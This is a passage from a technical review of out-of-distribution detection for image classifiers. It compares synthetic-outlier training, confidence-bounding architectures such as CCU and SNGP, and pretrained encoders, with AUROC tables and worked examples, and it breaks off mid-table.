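In many dimensions, those points are closer to the data than one might expect of outliers. If 128 features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical vector lies about 11.3 units from its class average. The least likely of 10,000 draws from the Gaussian lies only about 14 units away, and the extra distance is spread over all 128 features. Whether such a vector resembles any real anomaly depends on how well a Gaussian describes the features.

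Geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses a more restricted set of directions. For each class, it finds the directions in which the normal features vary most and excludes those that together account for 90% of the variance. It then starts at the class average and moves along one of the remaining directions, where normal features hardly vary, stopping at a random distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the Mahalanobis distances of held-out normal images.

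With the same 128 Gaussian features, these percentiles are at distances of about 12.5 and 13.0. The outlier's total distance is no greater than that of a slightly unusual normal image, but all of it lies in one direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, the outlier is 1.25 to 1.30 from the average, or about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations. A normal vector would practically never go that far in a single direction.

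The added loss is max(0, S(normal) − S(outlier) + m), where S is based on the energy and m is the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of S for the normal images in the batch. (The formula printed for S lacks the minus sign that the energy has elsewhere in the paper, and would reward the opposite order.)

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested it mostly on anomalies that resemble the normal data. In Colored MNIST each digit has its own colour, and the anomalies are digits in the wrong colour. The dog test has ten known breeds and five others, so that a golden retriever is normal and a Labrador isn't. MVTec contains industrial parts with and without defects. The normal retina images range from eyes with no diabetic damage to eyes with the most severe kind, and the anomalies show other eye diseases. The figures are AUROCs:

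| Data set | No outliers | VOS | Geometric method, main result | Geometric method, mean of five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| Dog breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| MVTec | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Retina | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.935 | 0.914 |

Averaged over five runs, the geometric method falls slightly behind NCIS, a diffusion-based method that averages 0.920, and behind VOS on two of the four data sets. These five-run averages are a better guide than the main results, which make the geometric method look clearly best. The figures for VOS and NCIS might also fall if averaged in the same way.

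The comparison with older scores is harder to trust. On the dogs, the highest logit has an AUROC of 0.584, while the energy score has 0.884 without training on outliers. With ten classes, these two scores normally rank images almost identically, so the networks or test conditions probably differed.

In one comparison, Karzanov and Detyniecki isolated the effect of the outliers' position by keeping VOS's loss and changing only where the outliers lay. AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.801 on the retina images, hardly changed on the dogs, and fell from 0.947 to 0.932 on Colored MNIST. On tests with more distant anomalies, such as textures and scenes, the geometric method did about as well as VOS when the normal data were CIFAR-10 or 100 ImageNet classes, and slightly worse when they were CIFAR-100.

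So directions of low variance sometimes help detect anomalies, but Li and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet features, described in the previous section, are a reason not to assume they always do. Detection in those experiments improved when the score gave such directions less weight.

### Outlier images from diffusion models

Dream-OOD, from 2023, turns synthetic feature vectors into images. It trains an encoder to place each photograph's features close to the vector that a text-to-image diffusion model uses for the name of the photograph's class. It then picks low-likelihood vectors and gives them to the diffusion model in place of the class name's vector. The resulting images almost, but not quite, belong to the class.

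In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that low likelihood doesn't guarantee that an outlier is in a useful position, so they target the boundaries between classes instead. Their method repeatedly moves each training image's features a small step in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It keeps the 5% of feature vectors that need the fewest steps, pushes them across the boundary and then two steps further, and generates images from them with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. This produces 100,000 outliers, 1,000 for each of 100 classes. The final detector trains on them with a loss like that of VOS.

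Liao and colleagues report these average AUROCs. NPOS is a variant of VOS that replaces the Gaussians with distances to near neighbours.

| Method | What it generates | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | Nothing | 0.771 | 0.895 |
| GAN | Images | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| VOS | Features | 0.795 | 0.900 |
| NPOS | Features | 0.859 | 0.890 |
| Dream-OOD | Images | 0.902 | 0.920 |
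| BOOD | Images | 0.974 | 0.924 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is very large, but on ImageNet-100 BOOD barely beats Dream-OOD. When textures are the anomalies for ImageNet-100, BOOD's AUROC is only 0.854, while ViM reaches 0.966 without using any outliers. ViM measures how far an image's features stray from the directions in which normal features vary. The CIFAR-100 anomalies were house numbers, scenes and textures, not new classes of similar objects. When Karzanov and Detyniecki tried Dream-OOD on dog breeds, it lowered the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.790.

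BOOD also provides the clearest example of outliers that are too near the training data. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected vectors without pushing them across the boundary, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.078. The detector had learned to treat images resembling its training data as outliers, so it ranked nearly every real anomaly as more normal than the normal photographs. Pushing a vector too far also causes problems, because it can end up well inside another known class.

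These methods use more than the normal data. Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of captioned images, and the outliers it generates draw on that collection. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may do worse on data very different from the diffusion model's training data. Close-up photographs of insect larvae might well be that different.

### Between the classes or around them

Researchers disagree about where to place synthetic outliers. BOOD puts them on the boundaries between classes. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's plots, VOS scatters them around each cluster, while the geometric method puts them on the far sides of neighbouring clusters.

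Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, criticise all such fixed rules. They work with graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds, and train a software agent to search the feature space for good places for outliers. When the agent is at distance d from the centre of a cluster of radius r, and d is less than r + δ, it receives a reward of −(1 − (d − r)/δ)². The reward rises from −1 at the cluster's edge to 0 at distance δ beyond it, so the agent learns to stay in the gaps between clusters. A decoder then turns the places it visits into graphs. Sun and colleagues report the best results so far on 12 of 25 benchmarks.

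The agent can't leave a sphere just large enough to hold all the training features, so the outliers come mostly from between the clusters. The reward and the sphere are still fixed rules about where useful outliers lie, and the agent only learns to follow them.

Training on outliers between classes can leave a detector unable to catch anomalies that lie beyond them. Suppose two classes lie at −3 and 3 on a line, and their logits at a point x are −x and x. Training on outliers at 0 can lower the network's confidence in the middle, where its highest logit is already low. But it doesn't help detect an anomaly at 30, where the highest logit is ten times that of a typical normal image. Outliers on the outer sides would help there but could leave the middle uncovered. A mixture is probably safest, since a detector may encounter anomalies in either place.

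### Anomaly types absent from training

No finite set of outliers can cover everything that isn't normal, and this is the main objection to all these methods. In two dimensions, six evenly spaced outliers are enough to have one within 30 degrees of every direction from the centre, but in 128 dimensions it takes more than 10^38. So if training on outliers works, it must be because the network generalises from them.

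Training with one kind of outlier often helps a detector catch other kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary web images as outliers and tested it on emojis. At a threshold that caught 95% of the emojis, the outlier training cut false alarms from 11.4% to 0.3%. For letters photographed in the street, it cut them from 6.4% to 0.1%. A modest number of outliers was enough. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, increasing the number of outlier classes from CIFAR-100 from 10 to 30 raised the average precision of the detector's flags from 78.5% to 85.1%, but increasing it to 50 added only 0.2 points. Using 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as using far more.

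Some of these tests are easier than they sound. The classifier detected emojis with an AUROC of 0.964 before it had trained on any outliers. The web collection contained no test images, but at that size it surely contained textures, bedrooms and street scenes, which are among the "unseen" anomalies for CIFAR.

Training with one set of outliers doesn't always help a detector reject others. A CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved, presumably because ten classes are too few. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with CIFAR photographs as outliers had no protection against handwritten letters, while one trained with letters was protected against photographs. A network can reject photographs by their colours and backgrounds, which doesn't help it reject letters. To reject letters, it has to learn the shapes of the digits, and this also helps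 it reject photographs, which don't have those shapes.

The success with street letters is compatible with this result. House numbers are also photographs, so colours and backgrounds couldn't separate them from the web images, and the network had to learn something about digits. The web collection was also far more varied than CIFAR.

The outliers therefore have to cover the cues that separate normal inputs from others. A varied collection of near outliers covers many of these cues, and a developer can partly check this by holding back some kinds of outlier for testing. Developers cannot test kinds that nobody has thought of, and the proof by Fang and colleagues that no detector works for every anomaly still applies. The Open-Insect results are consistent with this, since training on images of other species helped with unknown local species but left many errors.

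### What synthesis in feature space cannot restore

If the encoder gives a known mayfly and an unknown one identical features, VOS can't give them different scores, wherever it places its virtual outliers. Adding a virtual outlier at the position they share would only make the detector flag both.

VOS trains the encoder at the same time, but its virtual outliers never pass through the encoder. They affect the final layer and the function φ directly, and the encoder only through how that layer and φ then process normal images. No image with a red stripe enters the network, and moving points in feature space can't train the encoder to detect one. The training might even encourage collapse, because pulling each class into a tighter cluster makes normal features easier to separate from virtual outliers.

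The large gains on dog breeds are consistent with this. They suggest that the network already represented much of what distinguishes a Labrador from a golden retriever, but that its energy scores reflected it poorly. Garrepalli found the same thing in ordinary classifiers, where better scoring improved detection more than better features did. Fitting an oracle detector to the features before and after VOS training would show how much of the gain came from better features and how much from better scoring.

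Real and generated images pass through the encoder, so training on them can teach it new features. Dream-OOD and BOOD get only part of this benefit, because they generate images from vectors in the encoder's feature space, and those vectors can't specify a difference the encoder doesn't represent. If the encoder doesn't represent red stripes, any that appear in the generated images would have to come from the diffusion model, which may have learned about striped insects from its own training photographs.

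## Constraining what a network does away from its training data

No collection of outliers covers every direction away from the training data, so some researchers restrict how the network itself can treat distant inputs, usually by changing its architecture. Without such restrictions, a classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, can rise as an input moves away from the data, and an encoder can place a distant input right next to normal ones.

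### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from the data

Many image classifiers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a classifier assigns almost 100% confidence to some class if an input moves far enough in almost any direction.

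Multiplying an input by a steadily growing number moves it outwards along a ray. As long as no ReLU in the network switches on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into linear regions where this holds. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one.

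In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate. The class whose logit rises fastest gains a lead over each other class that grows in proportion to distance. Its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead over each other class)),

which approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes, and one class's logit leads the other's by 0.2 per unit of distance, starting from zero. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88 at distance 10 and 1/(1 + e^(−10)) = 0.99995 at distance 50. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident. If the constant is 10, the classifier still reaches the same two levels of confidence, at distances of 100 and 500.

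The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or a close variant, and the usual kinds of pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in any linear region, because the gap between their logits might then never grow. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. "Almost any direction" excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the fastest growth.

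The theorem also needs an unbounded input space, and images don't have one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are never more than √3072, or 55.4, apart. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on images of random static, multiplying each image's pixel values until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1, which set about 88% of them to 1. The theorem doesn't cover these clipped images, but the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

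The theorem concerns only the differences between logits, so scores computed from the softmax probabilities can fail where scores that use the raw logits work. For example, if two logits are −0.1d and −0.3d at distance d, the confidence rises towards 1 as d grows while the highest logit falls, so a detector that uses the highest logit would flag the input. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on a classifier's output can identify these inputs, which is true of softmax scores but too strong for scores that use the raw logits. In other directions, however, the highest logit rises without limit, and both kinds of score fail.

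Other classifiers become less confident farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps e^(−γd²), one for each training point, where d is the distance to that point. Far from the data, all the bumps approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal. Suppose there are ten classes, γ is 1, and the bump weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. By Hein and colleagues' bound, every class then has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is 2.64 units from the nearest training point. This happens because the designer chose bumps that fade with distance. The training data don't determine that choice, which fits the first premise.

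Hein and colleagues also tried two training methods to lower a ReLU classifier's confidence. CEDA trains the classifier to be unsure about blurred noise images. ACET first changes each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 to find the image on which the classifier is most confident, then trains on that image. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Anomalies | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
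| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

CEDA works on the noise it trained on but gives no protection on inputs a short distance from that noise. ACET protects against those inputs too, but neither method helps with photographs of new classes. The theorem also still applies to ACET. On CIFAR-10, ACET raises the median factor by which an input must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stays at 9.9.

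### Mixing the classifier with an explicit alternative

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the formula for the classifier's probabilities. Their method, CCU, gives class y the probability

[p(x) f_y(x) + λ q(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ q(x)],

where f_y(x) is the network's softmax probability, K is the number of classes, p is a density for normal inputs, q is a density for everything else, and λ is the assumed number of outside inputs per normal one. This is essentially the formula that the best possible classifier would learn from outlier exposure. That method leaves the network to learn the mixture, while CCU builds it in.

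In CCU, p and q are each a sum of 100 Gaussians. These sums model images much less well than a normalizing flow, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to control. Training keeps every Gaussian in q at least twice as wide as the widest one in p. Far from the data, the ratio of q to p therefore keeps growing with distance, and every class probability approaches 1/K.

For a one-dimensional example, let p have standard deviation 1 and q standard deviation 2, both centred at 0, with ten classes and λ = 1. Then p/q = 2e^(−3x²/8). Suppose the network itself is completely certain of one class everywhere:

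| x | p/q | Confidence after mixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.1002 |

By x = 5, the network's certainty has almost no effect. The confidence at the centre is only 0.70 because, in one dimension, p is just twice as high as q there. In 20 dimensions, p would be 2²⁰ times as high as q.

The same densities give a guarantee for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Between 5 and 7, p is at most its value at 5 and q is at least its value at 7, so p/q is at most 2e^(−12.5 + 6.125) = 0.0034. The confidence therefore can't exceed 0.103 anywhere in that range. The true maximum is 0.1002, so the bound is a little loose, but it covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

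Meinke and Hein applied this to 200 images of random static. Around each one, they computed the largest neighbourhood in which CCU's confidence on a ten-class task is at most 11%, then searched it for images that fool other detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, every search against outlier exposure found an image that got more confidence than the median normal photograph. The AUROC on these images was 0 for outlier exposure, 0.999 for ACET and 1 for CCU.

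On ordinary test images, the guarantee makes little difference:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | CCU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random static | 0.968 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |

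Outlier exposure and CCU both trained on the same large collection of web images, which probably explains most of their gains on photographs. CCU does better than outlier exposure on static but slightly worse on anomalies that resemble the normal data. Where p is much larger than q, the formula leaves the network's confidence almost unchanged, so a photograph of an unknown mayfly in that region gets whatever confidence the network assigns it.

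Any sufficiently wide q would give the same limit far from the data, so the guarantee there doesn't depend on real outliers. It also covers only confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that gave every class 10% on every image would satisfy it, so the guarantee is useful only alongside evidence that normal images still get high confidence, which CCU's AUROCs provide.

### Encoders that preserve distance

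Low confidence far from the data is less useful if feature collapse has already placed a distant input's features among those of normal inputs. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that a classifier needs an encoder that roughly preserves distances and an output layer that becomes less certain with distance in feature space. A network with such an encoder but an ordinary output layer is still a ReLU classifier, so the theorem applies. The encoder must also preserve distances, because the output layer can't react to differences that the encoder has removed.

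They justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose there are two classes, nothing is known about the labels outside the training region, and the loss is the sum of squared errors in the probabilities. Predicting 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.02 if the favoured class is right and 1.62 if it is wrong. Predicting 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0.5 either way, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. The best overall prediction is then a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities, where the classifier's weight is the probability that the input comes from inside the training region. Meinke and Hein's formula has the same form.

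Liu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty must increase with distance from the data, but they define that distance as the average squared distance to the training points. If a sensor's normal readings are −1 and 1, equally often, this average is 2 at either normal reading and only 1 at the empty midpoint. Under a score based on this definition, the midpoint would look more normal than the data. Their method doesn't have this problem because it depends mainly on nearby training points.

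To preserve distances, they use residual layers, which add a computed change g(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. For two inputs x and x′,

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).

The last bracket has a length of at most c times the distance between x and x′. At worst, it points directly against x − x′ and cancels that much of it, or points the same way and adds that much. Therefore

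(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

Researchers call a two-sided bound like this bi-Lipschitz. With c = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart end up between 5 and 15 units apart. With c = 1, the lower bound is zero, and a layer with g(x) = −x would send every input to the same point. The bounds multiply across layers, so L layers give factors of (1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L.

Spectral normalization keeps c small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it is above a chosen limit, scales the matrix down to that limit. For example, if the spectral norm is 3 and the limit is 0.9, the method multiplies all the weights by 0.3. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the limit also holds for the whole layer.

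### SNGP, DUQ and DDU

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this encoder with a Gaussian process as the output layer. A Gaussian process predicts a logit and its variance. The variance is small near the training points and grows towards a fixed maximum away from them. With a single training point, a maximum of 1 and no noise, the variance at distance d in feature space is 1 − e^(−d²), or 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. SNGP averages the softmax probabilities over the plausible logits, so a large variance makes the class probabilities more equal.

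An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large data sets. SNGP approximates it by taking 1,024 random weighted sums of the features, computing the cosine of each, and learning one weight per cosine for each class. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit and the ReLU theorem doesn't apply.

DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) learns a centre for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its score. It adds a penalty to the loss when the network's output changes too quickly or too slowly with its input, instead of using spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues warn that in a residual layer, which computes x + g(x), this penalty can push g towards zero, so that the layer returns its input unchanged.

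DDU, from a 2021 paper by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags inputs whose features have low density under these Gaussians. As argued earlier, thresholding a density this way implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly through feature space.

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with DUQ, with an average of ten separately trained networks, and with versions of SNGP that had only one of its two parts. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures what share of a detector's flags are correct as the threshold changes. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test set, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROCs.

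| Normal data | Anomalies | Ordinary network | DUQ | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ten networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.781 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
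| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.780 |

SNGP does best in every row and takes 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 38.1 for the ten networks. The CIFAR-100 rows are the best evidence for the theory, because the two parts help together but not alone. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, either part alone provides most of the gain.

The method also worked on text. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and tested whether it could recognise requests that fitted none of them. The AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.922 with spectral normalization, to 0.941 with the Gaussian process, and to 0.969 with both.

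### Why the distance bound promises little for images

SNGP's gains on photographs probably don't come from the bound. With c = 0.5, ten layers are only guaranteed to preserve 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the distance between two inputs. Two small images are at most 55.4 apart, so even the most distant pair is only guaranteed to be 0.054 apart in feature space. At that distance from the single training point in the earlier example, the Gaussian process would have a variance of 0.003, hardly more than at the training point. With c = 0.1, ten layers would preserve at least 35% of the distance, a useful guarantee, but each layer could then change distances by at most 10%, which leaves little room to separate similar classes.

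Most encoders don't satisfy even the weak bound, because they reduce the number of dimensions. A linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 1,024 features leaves at least 2,048 independent directions in which an image can change without affecting the features. Any continuous nonlinear map between these spaces must also send some different inputs to the same point. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the 2020 paper, requires the input and feature spaces to have equal dimension, a restriction the 2020 paper doesn't state. It calls strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" and recommends relaxing the limit on c until the network classifies well.

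An encoder can still roughly preserve the distances between photographs if photographs vary in only a few ways. Liu and colleagues rely on this possibility. But whether the encoder can do this depends on which inputs it has to keep apart, and for anomalies nobody knows that in advance.

Preserving distance would be undesirable because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Suppose an unknown mayfly differs from a known one only by a red stripe that covers 12 pixels and changes each of their 36 colour values by 0.3. The two photographs are 0.3 × √36 = 1.8 apart. Brightening the photograph of the known mayfly by 0.05 everywhere moves it further, by 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8. An encoder that preserved these distances exactly would place the original photograph closer to the unknown species than to its own brighter copy. A good detector has to ignore the change in brightness, as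 a good classifier does, and also notice the stripe.

Liu and colleagues state their theory for any "suitable" distance, such as difference in meaning between sentences. However, their derivation for residual layers uses the same distance before and after each layer, and spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance. If the first layer receives pixels, the method preserves Euclidean distances between images' pixel values.

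Two newer results, described earlier, raise doubts about both parts of SNGP. In Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a Bayesian final layer, detection got worse with more normal data. SNGP's output layer is also Bayesian and has only 1,024 weights per class, so enough varied training data could determine all of them. Its variance would then be small even for unfamiliar inputs, whereas an exact Gaussian process would stay uncertain far from the data. The 2026 work on flow matching attributed a different problem to the smoothness of networks, which sends unfamiliar inputs along paths like those of valid data. SNGP's upper bound on how fast the output can change makes a network smoother, so it could make this problem worse unless the lower bound keeps the inputs apart.

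### Whether the constraints help in practice

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested these methods on images that get gradually worse, for instance through blur or noise. They measured whether each method's uncertainty separates the network's wrong predictions from its correct ones, so the AUROCs below show how well a method predicts errors, not how well it detects anomalies. In the last two rows, the network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. The light and the rain change in the simulation.

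| Test images | Softmax entropy | Several networks | SNGP | DUQ | DDU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, degraded | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.673 |
| CIFAR-100, degraded | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.788 | Training failed | 0.635 |
| Street scenes, degraded | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.833 | Training failed | 0.731 |
| Simulated driving | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.853 | Training failed | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP is the only constrained method that consistently beats softmax entropy, which needs no change to the network. But in their results for simulated driving, SNGP does very slightly worse than softmax entropy. They could not train DUQ on CIFAR-100 because its class centres became too unstable, although Liu and colleagues had trained it on that dataset.

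DDU may still detect anomalies well despite its poor results, because its score measures how unusual the features are and doesn't depend on the prediction. A slightly blurred photograph of a common mayfly may have unusual features and still be easy to identify. Postels and colleagues found that the constrained methods were competitive at detecting OOD inputs, so their objection matters most to users who want to know which labels to trust. It may not matter to an ecologist who sends every flagged insect to an entomologist, but one who uses the score to discard unreliable counts would throw away many good ones.

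Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger constraint on distances did not consistently improve these methods, as it should if the constraint is what makes them work. They trained networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, a stronger constraint went with worse prediction of errors (correlation −0.83). For SNGP and DDU, the correlations were weaker and had opposite signs. The strength of the constraint was also only weakly related to OOD detection. Postels and colleagues suspect that this is because Euclidean distance means little for images.

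A weak correlation doesn't rule out a benefit, since the best constraint may be a moderate one. Features can collapse without any constraint, but a very strict one leaves the layers able to do very little. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the Gaussian process helped only when combined with spectral normalization, which suggests that some constraint is useful. But if a moderate strength is best, the developer has to find it, and may not be able to tell from normal data alone which strength detects anomalies best.

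MIR was the only method that predicted errors clearly better as its extra training term got stronger, with a correlation of 0.76, and it doesn't constrain distances. It adds a decoder that reconstructs the image from the features, much like Garrepalli's hybrid network. This trains the encoder to keep details that the class labels don't require. If the decoder's loss is based on pixel differences, though, leaving out a thin red stripe still adds little to the loss. MIR also predicted errors no better than softmax entropy on most tests, with AUROCs of 0.790 on degraded CIFAR-10 images and 0.726 on degraded CIFAR-100.

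## Whether broad pretraining already covers the surrounding region

Many developers now start from an encoder pretrained on millions or billions of varied images instead of training one on their own normal data. If such an encoder has features for stripes, wings, leaves and trash, an insect detector built on it may need no outliers, constraints or reference distribution of its own. This is probably the best reply to the argument that a detector needs a model of more than its training distribution.

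### Dietterich's nested worlds

In his 2024 talk, Dietterich draws four regions, each inside the next. The task is the problem the system has to solve, such as naming 54 taxa. The modelled universe is everything the system's features can represent. The known universe is everything the designer knows about. The possible universe is everything that could turn up, and is presumably unlimited.

A narrow system such as the insect classifier has a modelled universe no larger than its task. Dietterich claims that large pretrained models make the modelled universe "nearly identical" to the known one, though he warns that what they learn may be unreliable. In his example, a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, would still be new to a self-driving car, but a broadly trained model should have features that can represent it and distinguish it from every known object.

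The claim that broad pretraining covers the surrounding region applies only to known things. Pretraining may still help with things nobody has seen, because most new things combine familiar parts. An undescribed mayfly, for example, has legs, gills and markings like those of other insects.

Training on everything available is one way to bring in the region around the data, so its success would still support the argument's conclusion. It would only remove the need for a separate step for each detector.

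### What pretrained features have achieved on images

Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, reports that the AUROC on a standard CIFAR-10 test rose from about 0.65 to nearly 0.99 in five years, mostly because of better representations. The test treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. In an early experiment, Liron Bergman and colleagues used features from a network trained on ImageNet and scored each image by its average distance to the two nearest normal images. This score beat the best methods at the time. It also worked on aerial and scientific images, which ImageNet doesn't contain.

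Most of those anomalies look quite unlike the normal class. New classes that resemble the known ones are a harder test, and recent encoders have improved on it too. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a family of image encoders that learn without labels. They left the encoders unchanged, fitted a single Gaussian to the features of normal images, and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of classes chosen to be difficult to tell from ImageNet's. The figures are AUROCs for three sizes of encoder:

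| Normal data | Anomalies | Small | Base | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on the features of ordinary classifiers in several of Dietterich and Guyer's tests. It works well on the features of the large DINOv3 encoder, without class labels or outliers. The choice of score also matters less with the large encoder. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with their own detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features. The two detectors' average AUROCs on ImageNet-200 differed by 0.093 with the small encoder and by 0.005 with the large one.

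These results are the best evidence for the reply, but an AUROC of 0.865 on SSB-hard still leaves many errors.

Vision-language models also detect distant anomalies better than those that resemble the normal data. CLIP, the most widely used, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A detector can then compare a photograph with the names of the known classes, without training on normal photographs. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.950 for distinguishing ImageNet images from images of plants and animals, scenes and textures. On SSB, whose classes are closer to ImageNet's, the six CLIP-based detectors compared in *ClusterMine* (2025) score between 0.797 and 0.860.

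CLIP detectors perform worse when the normal data suit CLIP less well. In *COOkeD* (2025), none of the CLIP detectors compared exceeded 0.70 when the normal data were textures and the anomalies were similar images. Increasing the number of known ImageNet classes from 200 to 1,000 also lowered performance by more than 10 points on the same set of similar anomalies. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) added a harder level, in which detectors must distinguish between ImageNet subsets with related content.

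Some CLIP detectors also treat the surrounding region separately. NegLabel compares each photograph with both the known class names and names from outside those classes, so the outside names act as a reference distribution in words. But in *COOkeD*'s tests on textures and satellite photographs, NegLabel often did worse than a method that uses only the known names. Adding a classifier trained on the normal data narrowed the gap between similar and distant anomalies.

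### Features that pretraining never taught

A pretrained encoder can miss an anomaly for the same reason as an ordinary classifier, if nothing in its training rewarded a feature for what is new. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* proposes looking for whatever part of an image the encoder fails to account for. Its anomaly score is

distance to the two nearest normal images in feature space + w × (1 − cosine between the image and its explanation),

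where w sets the balance.

The explanation comes from a B-cos network. Each unit gives a large output only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For a given image, the network amounts to a single weighted sum of the pixels. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and training pushes them to resemble the parts of the image that drive the output. Content that the encoder doesn't use is missing from the explanation, which lowers the cosine.

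The winged elephant shows how the two terms differ. Let three numbers stand for the trunk, ears and wings in an image, and let the encoder keep only the first two:

| Animal | Image | Explanation | Distance from an ordinary elephant's features | 1 − cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary elephant | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
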